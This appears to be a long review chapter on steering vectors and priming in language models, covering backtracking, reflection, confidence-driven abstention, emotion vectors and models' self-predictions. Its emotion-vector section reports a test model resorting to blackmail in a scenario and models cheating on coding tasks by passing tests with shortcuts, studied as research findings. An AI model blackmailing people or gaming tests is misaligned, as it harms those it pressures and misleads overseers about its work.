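Ward and colleagues built a vector from the base model's activations that made the reasoning model write backtracking words more often. When they compared their vectors with the output weights for "wait" and "but", this one did not point towards either word. It therefore seems to affect an earlier stage of the computation rather than directly raising the probability of these words at the output.

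That stage is only part of what leads to backtracking. The direction was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The main measure counts words rather than changes of plan, although Ward and colleagues checked it against human and GPT-4o judgements of backtracking.

### Reasoning behaviours in base models

Ward and colleagues built one version of the vector from the reasoning model's activations and another by running the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means an identical direction). Steering with either one made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Training seems to have given the reasoning model a new use for a signal that the base model already had.

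Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found some reflection in a base model too. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its own reasoning in 0.6% of answers to a set of maths problems. When they gave it the beginning of a reasoning model's trace, up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. The reasoning model reflected in almost all cases.

Some of this increase can be explained without any hidden skill, because the inserted traces are written in an informal, self-questioning style in which "wait" is common. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model's activations differed between places that led to reflection and places that did not, even at the same punctuation mark or word. They used this difference to build a vector. In the best results across several tests, strengthening the vector improved accuracy by 12%, and weakening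 it shortened the output by over 32% without much loss of accuracy.

The strongest evidence that base models already have useful reasoning behaviours comes from Venhoff and colleagues, who steered a base model as it generated text. Wherever a reasoning model would have produced a different token, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 steering vectors, each for a different behaviour. The researchers had trained these vectors to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's, instead of computing them by subtracting average activations.

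On school maths problems, this raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the reasoning model made from it. Across four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and three sets of problems, steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. For four models trained to imitate another model's traces, it closed only 11%. It closed almost none of the gap for the Llama pair studied by Ward and colleagues, which is consistent with their failure to make that base model backtrack.

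The choice of direction mattered. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, by 28% and 13% of the gap, and choosing a behaviour at random closed only 20% to 28% of it.

The reasoning model determined when each behaviour was needed, so the base model did not do all this by itself. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. The word "wait" contributed little to this, since Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever writes it.

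### Turning reflection up or down

Steering can also show how much a reasoning model depends on its reflections. *ReflCtrl* takes the average activation at the start of reflective reasoning steps and subtracts the average at the start of ordinary ones. It adds the resulting vector only at the first token of each new step, because strong steering at every token reduces accuracy. The table gives accuracy and average length on a standard set of 500 maths problems, averaged over ten runs.

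| Model | Reflection turned down | No steering | Reflection turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1%, 2,738 tokens | 86.0%, 4,001 tokens | 86.9%, 6,018 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89.2%, 2,247 tokens | 91.4%, 3,315 tokens | 91.9%, 5,789 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 92.7%, 2,993 tokens | 93.1%, 3,786 tokens | 93.1%, 5,029 tokens |

Turning reflection up made the output 33% to 75% longer and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Turning it down lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost four points but hardly affected the largest. On easier school problems, the 14-billion-parameter model used 43% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. Much of the reflection in the larger models therefore seems unnecessary on these problems.

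The smallest model's accuracy fell most on problems of medium difficulty, by 6.8 points, compared with 3.2 on easy problems and 0.2 on those it usually got wrong. Reflection seems to help most when the model can solve a problem but not reliably, though only 41 problems counted as medium.

In *ReflCtrl*, turning reflection down in two smaller models removed 75% to 85% of the text in reflective steps and 34% to 44% of the rest. This effect was fairly specific, although the paper does not compare its vector with a random one.

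Reflection is harder to separate from its vocabulary here. The researchers identified reflective steps by their stock phrases, and the first token of such a step is often "Wait", so the vector may partly represent the word. Ward and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by using tokens that came before the word.

Searching for the listed phrases found 59% of the places where another model judged that reflection began, and missed others such as "Hold on, is that right?" A vector built from that model's judgements pointed in a similar direction to the phrase-based vector (cosine similarity 0.81) and had similar effects, so the phrase-based vector probably represents more than the listed words.

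*ReflCtrl* proposes that uncertainty triggers reflection. Steps just before a reflective one had an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.60 before other steps. Activations along the reflection direction also helped predict whether an answer was right, although for QwQ-32B the prediction was only slightly better than chance. Both findings are correlations, so testing whether uncertainty triggers reflection would require changing the model's confidence.

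### Confidence and declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's confidence affected how often it declined to answer. Their study had four phases.

In the first, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, adjusted to match how often the model was right. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly.

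The second phase added abstaining as a fifth option and included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these choices much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining (average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.12) and 25 on which it had little preference (0.29 and 0.27). The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the steering vector should not simply represent whether an answer is correct.

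The model abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions without steering, 66.5% when the vector pushed it hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when the vector pushed it hardest towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. Raising the threshold made the models abstain more often, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model would decline. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold.

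#### The mediation analysis

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a proposed intermediate step. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. These shares are approximate because the separate effects in this kind of model don't add up exactly to the total.

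The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The proposed intermediate step is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain much of the change in abstention.

The vector also came from questions that differed in this gap, and abstaining was always option 5. Some of the steering effect could therefore come from a general tendency to choose or avoid "5". Varying the number of the abstention option between questions would test this. The third phase shows that an internal state can control abstention, but interpreting that state as confidence depends partly on the other phases.

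#### What the model says about its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. In a separate run after the first phase, the model saw the question and its own answer and chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

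The rating can't have caused the abstention, because it was not in the text when the model chose whether to answer, so something else must connect them. One candidate is the model's internal state just before it answers. In Gemma, activations at that point predicted both the verbal ratings and the probabilities. Once the researchers had used the activations to predict one measure, adding the other improved the prediction little.

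A model's statements about its confidence can therefore help predict its behavior without influencing that behavior. The result might be different if the model wrote "I'm not sure" just before choosing, because the phrase would then be part of the text it was continuing. The study did not test this because it deliberately kept reasoning out of the answers.

### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

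Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports cases in which steering changed a model's behavior but left little sign in its text. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model and used its activations to extract a vector for each emotion.

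The vectors respond to more than emotional words. For example, when the painkiller dose in a user's message rose to dangerous levels and the rest of the message stayed the same, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, which may be a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood of the model.

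One test used a blackmail scenario much like the one with Kyle and his affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

Other emotions had less regular effects, and more negative emotion did not always lead to worse conduct. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

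The second test used programming tasks whose requirements the model could not meet honestly, though it could pass the tasks' tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. In an unsteered example, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it, which showed that the link was causal.

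#### Whether the vectors represent emotions

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. A story about desperation usually also describes someone with few options left, so a vector built from such stories could represent the emotion or the situation. On this reading, the "desperate" vector becomes less active when the model finds a shortcut because the model now has a way forward.

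Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made the model more likely to stop and think before destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a character trait, but both vectors could represent a situation that calls for care. The "satisfied" vector also became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is weaker evidence, because a person who wrongly believed a proof was finished would be satisfied too.

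*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that emotions reorganise how people and animals process information, for example by narrowing attention, and that Claude's representations have no such effect on its processing. Both objections concern what to call the state. Changing it altered what the model did, whether it represents desperation or a shortage of options.

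#### Cheating without emotional words

Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" increased cheating by about the same amount, but the model's text could be very different. With less "calm", the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" With more "desperate", its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no visible emotion.

A state can affect a model's choice without affecting the tone in which the model explains it. The composed cheating is therefore not evidence against desperation as the cause, though Peiris argues that it is, on the grounds that more desperation should have produced visibly desperate text. Anthropic's claim is also limited to some cases, so the vector may have changed the wording in others.

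For self-framing phrases, the composed cases matter more than the outbursts because cheating increased in them without emotional words, so the words can't have been necessary. In the outbursts, both increased together, and the words may have contributed to the cheating or only accompanied it. The outbursts also show that "wait" need not lead to a correction, since it appeared there alongside cheating.

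Even in the composed cases, the rest of the text may affect whether the model cheats. A calm argument for taking the shortcut may lead a model to take it, even if the "desperate" vector made the argument more likely. Researchers could test this by stopping such a trace before the model cheats, turning off the steering and resampling the rest. If the unsteered model still cheated more often than it did from ordinary traces, the written argument would be causing part of the increase.

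## Psychologists' priming tests applied to language models

Researchers prime a language model by placing a word, sentence or picture in its input, then measure how its later responses change. Models reuse recent words and sentence structures much as people do, though not always in the same pattern. Pictures and unrelated text can also change a model's decisions or shorten its reasoning, but these effects are harder to match with human priming.

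### Repeated words

Ren and Wang's August 2026 study of repeated words, mentioned earlier, consisted of two experiments, each with a matching experiment on people. It covered seven base models and eight instruct models (those with instruction training), and all of them had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the models sorted 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "hammer", into living and nonliving things. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Ren and Wang scored each response by its margin,

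margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

and defined priming as the margin at a later appearance minus the margin at the first. A positive score means that repetition helped.

The second experiment used sentences with many reasonable endings. For example, only 9% of people complete "James had to see his doctor about his" with "rash". Each of 21 target words fitted four such sentences, and the completed sentences stayed in the model's context. Here the score was

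priming = log P(target word in a later sentence) − log P(target word in the first sentence).

| | Base models | Instruct models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 | 92.3% → 97.1% correct |
| Completing sentences | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 | 11.2% → 41.7% gave the target word |
| Decline with distance | None | In most models | Yes |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, repetition made the target word 8 to 62 times as likely in base models and about 2 to 6 times as likely in instruct models. In the sentence task, the gain shrank with distance in all eight instruct models, and the decline remained significant in six of them after correction for multiple tests.

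People's gains from repetition faded with distance, as did those of most instruct models. Repetition never made people worse, but it hurt two of the instruct models in the sorting task. The human and model scores have different units, so only the shape of the results is comparable. The human sorting task also used only 10 of the 182 nouns.

Ren and Wang explain the contrast with cognitive psychology's distinction between automatic and controlled processing. Automatic processing is fast, hard to disrupt and triggered by the stimulus alone, while controlled processing is slower and depends on context. They call the base models automatic because a repeated word helped them at any distance, and the instruct models controlled because the benefit depended on the rest of the context.

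To test this, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the sorting task with dots but left the nouns in place. The base models still gained 0.70 on average, while the instruct models did worse by an average of 2.36 than at the noun's first appearance. The base models' remaining gain supports the idea that the word itself has some effect, but it was only about 15% of the original gain, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier answer available to copy. This is more like looking something up than recognising a word faster. It is also uncertain whether the term "controlled" fits, since Ren and Wang acknowledge that further training may simply have taught the instruct models to avoid repetition.

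Repetition priming may help explain the earlier finding that one "wait" makes another much more likely. Some later uses could come from the word already appearing in the text rather than from new doubts.

### Sentence structure in generated text

Tests of structural priming in models need a careful control, because almost any preceding sentence may have an effect. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that a sentence with the same meaning but a different structure had an effect 96% as large as that of a sentence with the same structure.

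Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, included a control of this kind. They measured what models write, whereas most earlier work had measured the probabilities that models assigned to ready-made sentences. Each of seven base models was given a sentence and then completed another, such as "The student sent a". The first sentence used the prepositional form ("gave the book to the man"), the double-object form ("gave the man the book") or neither. A classifier labelled the form of each completion. The table shows the averages for the seven models.

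| Preceding sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| The other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Same form, unrelated content | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Same form, with a shared noun | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model used each form more often after a sentence of the same form than after any control. But more than half of the rise in prepositional completions, from 9.1% to 19.9%, also occurred after a double-object sentence. The matching structure added only about 7 points for the prepositional form and 5 for the double-object form.

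These figures still imply a strong effect on the choice between the two forms. The odds of a prepositional rather than a double-object completion were about 2.9 times as high after a prepositional sentence as after a double-object sentence. The human average reported earlier, a rise from 50% to 63%, corresponds to odds about 1.7 times as high. The comparison is rough because the materials differ, and Pucci and colleagues had no human data on the same sentences.

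Some details of the pattern also match human priming. The rarer double-object form roughly doubled after a matching sentence, while the more common form rose by about a third. Psychologists call this stronger priming of rarer forms the inverse frequency effect, and one explanation is that a surprising sentence causes a larger adjustment. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, use the effect to test whether models learn from their context in this way. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that a shared verb strengthened structural priming in ChatGPT and Vicuna, as it does in people.

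Models do not match people completely, though. According to *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), priming is stronger for the prepositional form in people and for the double-object form in models. In Pucci and colleagues' results, which form shows stronger priming depends on the measure, because the prepositional form rose more in percentage points and the double-object form more in proportion.

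The researchers' evidence on lexical and semantic priming is weaker. Completions that repeated the structure of the preceding sentence also shared more of its words and were closer to it in meaning. But the researchers did not vary structure, shared words and meaning separately, and a prepositional completion tends to share the word "to" with a prepositional prime anyway. The shared noun had a large effect on double-object completions, but the reported rates cover only completions that match the prime, so the noun may have made both forms more common.

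Pucci and colleagues also labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand. In all three models, prepositional completions were more common after an unrelated prepositional sentence than after no sentence, but the difference was significant in only one. The sample of 100 completions per condition was probably too small to confirm the smaller effects.

### Pictures and cooperation

*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) came closer to testing behavioural priming. Six older models that accept images played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With each choice, the model saw one of 60 generated pictures, 30 showing a kind, helpful person and 30 showing a selfish, aggressive person. Each model made 200 choices per picture, always as the first move of a game.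 The table shows how often five of the models defected.

| Model | No picture | Kind person | Selfish person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 37% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86% | 79.4% | 79.5% |

The sixth model, GPT-4o, defected in 0.3% of choices after kind pictures and 1.6% after selfish ones. The content of the picture made a significant difference in every model except Llama. But in Pixtral, much of the effect came from having any picture at all, since even a kind picture raised defection by 26 points, while the difference between kind and selfish pictures was only 10 points.

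Ong reports effect sizes of d = 1.2 to 2.0 for the four clearest cases, but the usual formula gives 0.9 to 1.4 from the published means and standard deviations. Even these lower values are based on averages over 200 choices, and averaging removes most of the random variation. For single choices, the same differences correspond to a d of about 0.1 to 0.3, which is a fairer figure to compare with human studies that measure each person once.

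It is unclear whether the pictures were incidental. The instructions did not mention them or connect them with the game, but a model could assume that an aggressive person in a picture was its opponent, and it would then be reasonable to defect. Adding "Ignoring the image" to the question left more than half of the difference in Claude, Qwen and Pixtral. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were deliberately following a hint, since they should then have been able to ignore it when told to.

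Having the models reason before answering removed most of the effect. The difference fell from 8.6 to 2.2 points in Qwen and from 10.1 to 0.7 in Pixtral. Reasoning also made both models defect more often overall, and it changed their behaviour more than the pictures did.

In a second test, Ong coloured mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red in the table of outcomes, or swapped the colours. Gemini defected 38.0% of the time when cooperation was green and 96.4% when defection was green. The effect was much smaller in three other models and absent in two. The colours were more relevant to the choice than the pictures were, because green and red often mean "do" and "don't", and they marked the outcomes the model was choosing between.

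Verbal cues have the same problem. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses cues from experiments in which people contributed more to a "Teamwork Game" than to a "Taxation Game". A player can reasonably infer from such a name what the game is for.

### Unrelated text and shorter reasoning

Text unrelated to a task can also change how a model works on it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. All five wrote less reasoning after the plays. Qwen3.5-27B's average fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in reasoning in the study was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions asked after it had answered an unrelated question, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage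 point.

Putting Shakespeare before the problem shortened the output mainly by reducing checking. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and wrote 36% less after that.

Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written with unrelated text in its context, removed the last 64 tokens of each, and had the model write them again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The table shows how often the reasoning ended within those tokens and how often it contained particular words.

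| | No Shakespeare | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ended | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt. Unrelated text can therefore make self-framing phrases less likely. Part of the decline occurs because the traces ended earlier, leaving less text in which another "wait" could appear.

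The researchers also added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning traces that the models had completed with Shakespeare's plays in the context. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% with them removed. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them. The benefit of a phrase depends on the rest of the context as well as on the reasoning it refers to. However, some of the gain could come from the extra text alone, because there was no neutral phrase for comparison.

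This cue was clearly incidental, because the plays contain no request for a short solution and the prompt labelled them "Old data". When Qwen3-32B mentioned them at all, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. Even when explicitly asked for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote 51% less with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt than without them.

A long or unfamiliar prompt seems to make models stop checking sooner, whatever its subject. Mathematical lemmas with their proofs shortened the reasoning about as much as Shakespeare did, so the effect does not look like priming by association.

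Training can restore the length of a model's reasoning without fully restoring its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with unrelated text added. After a long unrelated conversation, the trained model wrote 2,606 tokens, up from 1,611 before training, but its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%. Without the conversation, the trained model scored 96.1%.

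### The prime stays in the context

In most human priming experiments, the prime is gone by the time the person responds, so it can affect the response only through the change it has made in the person. A model's prime stays in its context, and the model can use it again at every later token, much like a participant who keeps the prime on a card throughout the experiment. When priming fades in an instruct model, the cause can't be that the model has lost the word, because the word is still in the context.

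Ren and Wang showed that priming can depend heavily on a model's attention to earlier words. They switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced the gain from priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruct version, switching off the selected heads made almost no difference.

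Removing the prime before the model responds is a more direct test. The Shakespeare resampling experiment did this, and Qwen3-32B became less than half as likely to end its reasoning once the plays were removed. Gemma 4 31B, however, ended its reasoning in 16.1% of cases with or without Shakespeare. An unrelated conversation raised that figure to 32.9%.

A prime can also affect a model's output after it is removed, through the text the model wrote under its influence. In the transplant experiments described earlier, reasoning written under a misleading hint led the model to the hinted answer even when placed in a prompt without the hint. To remove all of a prime's influence, a researcher would also have to delete everything the model wrote after it.

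### Models may know the published results

A participant in a priming experiment usually does not know what the researchers expect. A language model's training data, however, may include the original paper and many textbook accounts of it, so the model could reproduce the published result without being susceptible to the prime. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

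A model that knows a study's materials may still fail to reproduce its data. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 human experiments from 100 published papers on 50 models. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human data. A model that had memorised the published data should have come closer, but a model could know a study's main finding without knowing how people answered each question. The experiments also concern commonsense reasoning, so they are a poor guide to famous priming studies.

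Studies that later failed to replicate can also help test whether a model merely repeats published findings, because such a model should show the effects that failed as well as those that held up. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, on models. The models seldom showed the effects that had failed to replicate in people, and they showed some of those that had replicated. This is evidence that the models were not simply copying the original papers. But the replication results were also public, so the models may have learned which effects had failed.

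*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, often with larger effects than in people. Models also showed significant effects where the original studies had found none. They could not have copied these from the published results, though they may have inferred what the researchers expected. Low variation may also explain the large effects. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers vary little, and a smaller standard deviation increases d even if the difference between the means stays the same.

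Prior knowledge is a more serious concern for the cooperation experiments than for the language ones. Ong reworded the prisoner's dilemma to make it less recognisable, but still called the choices C and D, the standard abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect". A model imitating published work on repetition priming should have shown the human pattern, but Ren and Wang's base models showed no fading, and two of their instruct models got worse with repetition, so imitation is a poor explanation for those results.

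## Statements of belief and character, and the behaviour that follows

When a model writes "Let me check", the next few sentences show whether it does. "I am careful" and "I value honesty" are claims about everything the model does, not about a particular action. Such a claim could be accurate and so help to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. Accurate or not, it could also change the model's behaviour while it remains in the context. Models' claims about themselves are poor predictors of their behaviour. Descriptions of character do change what models do, but often in ways that have little to do with what the descriptions mean.

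### Whether the claims predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do something and compared the answers with how often they did it. They used nine evaluations and models from six developers. The evaluations covered behaviours such as demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation has many conditions. For example, the conditions in the evaluation of giving in to pushback are academic subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

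| Who predicted what | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its record on other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
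| Other models about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 |

The +0.04 partly reflects blanket denial. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant answer can't distinguish one subject from another. Seeing the items improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, and each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). The average behaviour of the other models, which can be used without asking the model any questions, was a much better guide (+0.53).

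On some tests, models may predict their own behaviour poorly because they behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to predict. In the evaluation of factual ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But on tests of whether agents keep to a company's policy, the share was as high as 97%, and self-predictions made with the items still reached only +0.11 and +0.22. The models saw only the opening of a long interaction in those tests, so the difficulty of forecasting may also have contributed.

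Models' predictions about themselves differed from their predictions about AI agents in general in one respect. Where a high rate of a behaviour is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower. Larger models' predictions about themselves were not detectably better than those of smaller models, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest improvement.

In the worked example at the start, "let me check" was informative because careful authors wrote it more often than hasty ones. Models' accounts of their own character seem to carry little information of this kind. But the study compares conditions within each model, so it doesn't test whether a model that calls itself honest is more honest than one that doesn't. It also measured the behaviour without the prediction in the context, so it can't show how having such a claim in the context affects a model's behaviour.

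### A model that reads its own description

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examines whether a model's description of itself can reproduce the model's choices. It is named after the quine, a computer program that prints its own code. Ten models each answered 110 questions about preferences, such as whether a headline should give a memorable rounded figure or the exact awkward one. Each model also wrote descriptions of itself, of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words. The researchers then put a description into the context of either a fresh copy of the model that wrote it or a different model, and asked the 110 questions again.

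The model had written these words, but it received them in a system prompt, where an operator normally puts instructions, rather than in its own turn, where a self-framing phrase would appear.

Similarity between two sets of choices is

F = 1 − average of JSD(p, q),

where p and q are the probabilities of choosing each option on a question before and after. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when the model is certain of opposite answers. A model that moved from 90% to 60% for its preferred option on every question would score about 0.91.

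| Text in the system prompt (about 500 words, except the first) | Similarity to the model's usual choices |
|---|---|
| The usual short prompt, repeated | 0.979 |
| Prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.918 |

A model's own description moved it further from its usual choices than an essay about ocean currents did. The extra shift was modest. It was statistically clear in comparison with the ocean essay, uncertain in comparison with the everyday scenes, and absent for 100-word texts. One model, grok-4.3, fell to 0.843 with its own description and only to 0.968 with the ocean essay. Another model's description had about the same effect on average, so it apparently matters little whether the text describes the model reading it. Unlike the essays, self-descriptions are also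 written in the first person and contain directives and refusals, and any of these differences could explain the extra shift.

A model that follows an inaccurate description of itself will depart from its usual choices, so a departure doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to follow the text. The test doesn't measure whether the choices moved towards the description, but the poor self-predictions in the previous study make this explanation plausible.

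The descriptions also did not make other models choose like the author. On average, readers were 0.01 to 0.03 further from the author with the description than without it, even when prompted to answer exactly as the entity described would. A plain list of the author's answers worked well in three of the models, raising similarity by 0.097 to 0.960, so a system prompt can carry the information.

A further control shows that a model's self-description can also pass on a character spelled out in its prompt. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words, including one that favoured caution and deference and another that favoured autonomy and risk. They had models describe themselves while following a policy, then gave those descriptions to other models. The readers' similarity to the model that wrote the description rose by 0.185, compared with 0.198 when they were given the policy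 itself. With ordinary self-descriptions, the same readers changed by −0.010 on the same questions. The comparison doesn't establish why ordinary descriptions fail, since the assigned characters were also further from the readers' own habits, which left more room for similarity to rise.

### A belief that the experimenter states

A statement of belief can also come from someone other than the model. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opinion affects how an agent carries out an unrelated task, such as researching ways to quit smoking. The opinions were about topics such as university tenure and the risks of colonising Mars. Before the task, the agent read that it believed a claim, did not believe it, or had formed no belief about it. Each condition had 250 runs.

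Agents averaged 5.93 web events (steps such as searches and page visits) with the belief, 7.26 with the disbelief and 7.32 with the neutral text. The difference between belief and disbelief was −1.33 (interval −2.26 to −0.41). Searches fell from 4.42 to 3.18, while the number of different sites hardly changed.

The experimenter wrote these statements and addressed them to the agent as "you", so they were neither the model's own words nor prefilling in the sense used here. The text also told the agent to act consistently with its belief and to let it influence what seemed reasonable. The disbelief condition had a matching instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference, but including it makes the experiment a poor test of influence by association. It is also unclear why an opinion about tenure should lead to fewer searches about smoking. An effect this hard to explain needs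 replication with other claims and tasks, and these experiments used only a handful of each.

In the researchers' main experiment, the agent came closer to stating a belief for itself. It first gave its opinion and then read an argument for the opposite side. The experimenter asked it to say whether it agreed, restate the new position in its own words, and name one consideration it would apply in future. Agents then averaged 7.38 web events, compared with 5.65 after a neutral conversation of the same form and 6.69 with no conversation.

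But it made almost no difference whether the agent changed its mind. Runs in which it adopted the new position averaged 7.38 web events, and those in which it did not averaged 7.40. Agents were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the conversation affected activity and not the belief. The direction of the effect was also inconsistent, with more activity after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one, but less with the assigned belief. Declaring an opinion had about as little effect here as the sentences about self-preservation had in the blackmail experiments.

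### Why training is a different process

A phrase in the context does not change the model's weights, and its influence ends with the conversation. If θ is the weights, h is the text so far, and Y is a later event, adding a phrase w changes the probability of Y from P(Y | h; θ) to P(Y | h, w; θ).

Training changes the weights θ themselves. The software runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the desired replies more probable. Afterwards the probability is P(Y | h; θ′), and the training sentences need not appear in the text. Their influence therefore remains even if a researcher deletes a sentence from the text or the model disregards a foreign one. The new weights apply in every later conversation, whatever its subject.

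Training a model on a set of replies can also change its behaviour in situations the replies don't cover. Many different changes to the weights would make those replies more probable, and some of them alter the character the model portrays. In people, the immediate effect of reading a sentence is harder to separate from learning, because reading also leaves some trace in memory.

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but their behaviour also changed, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

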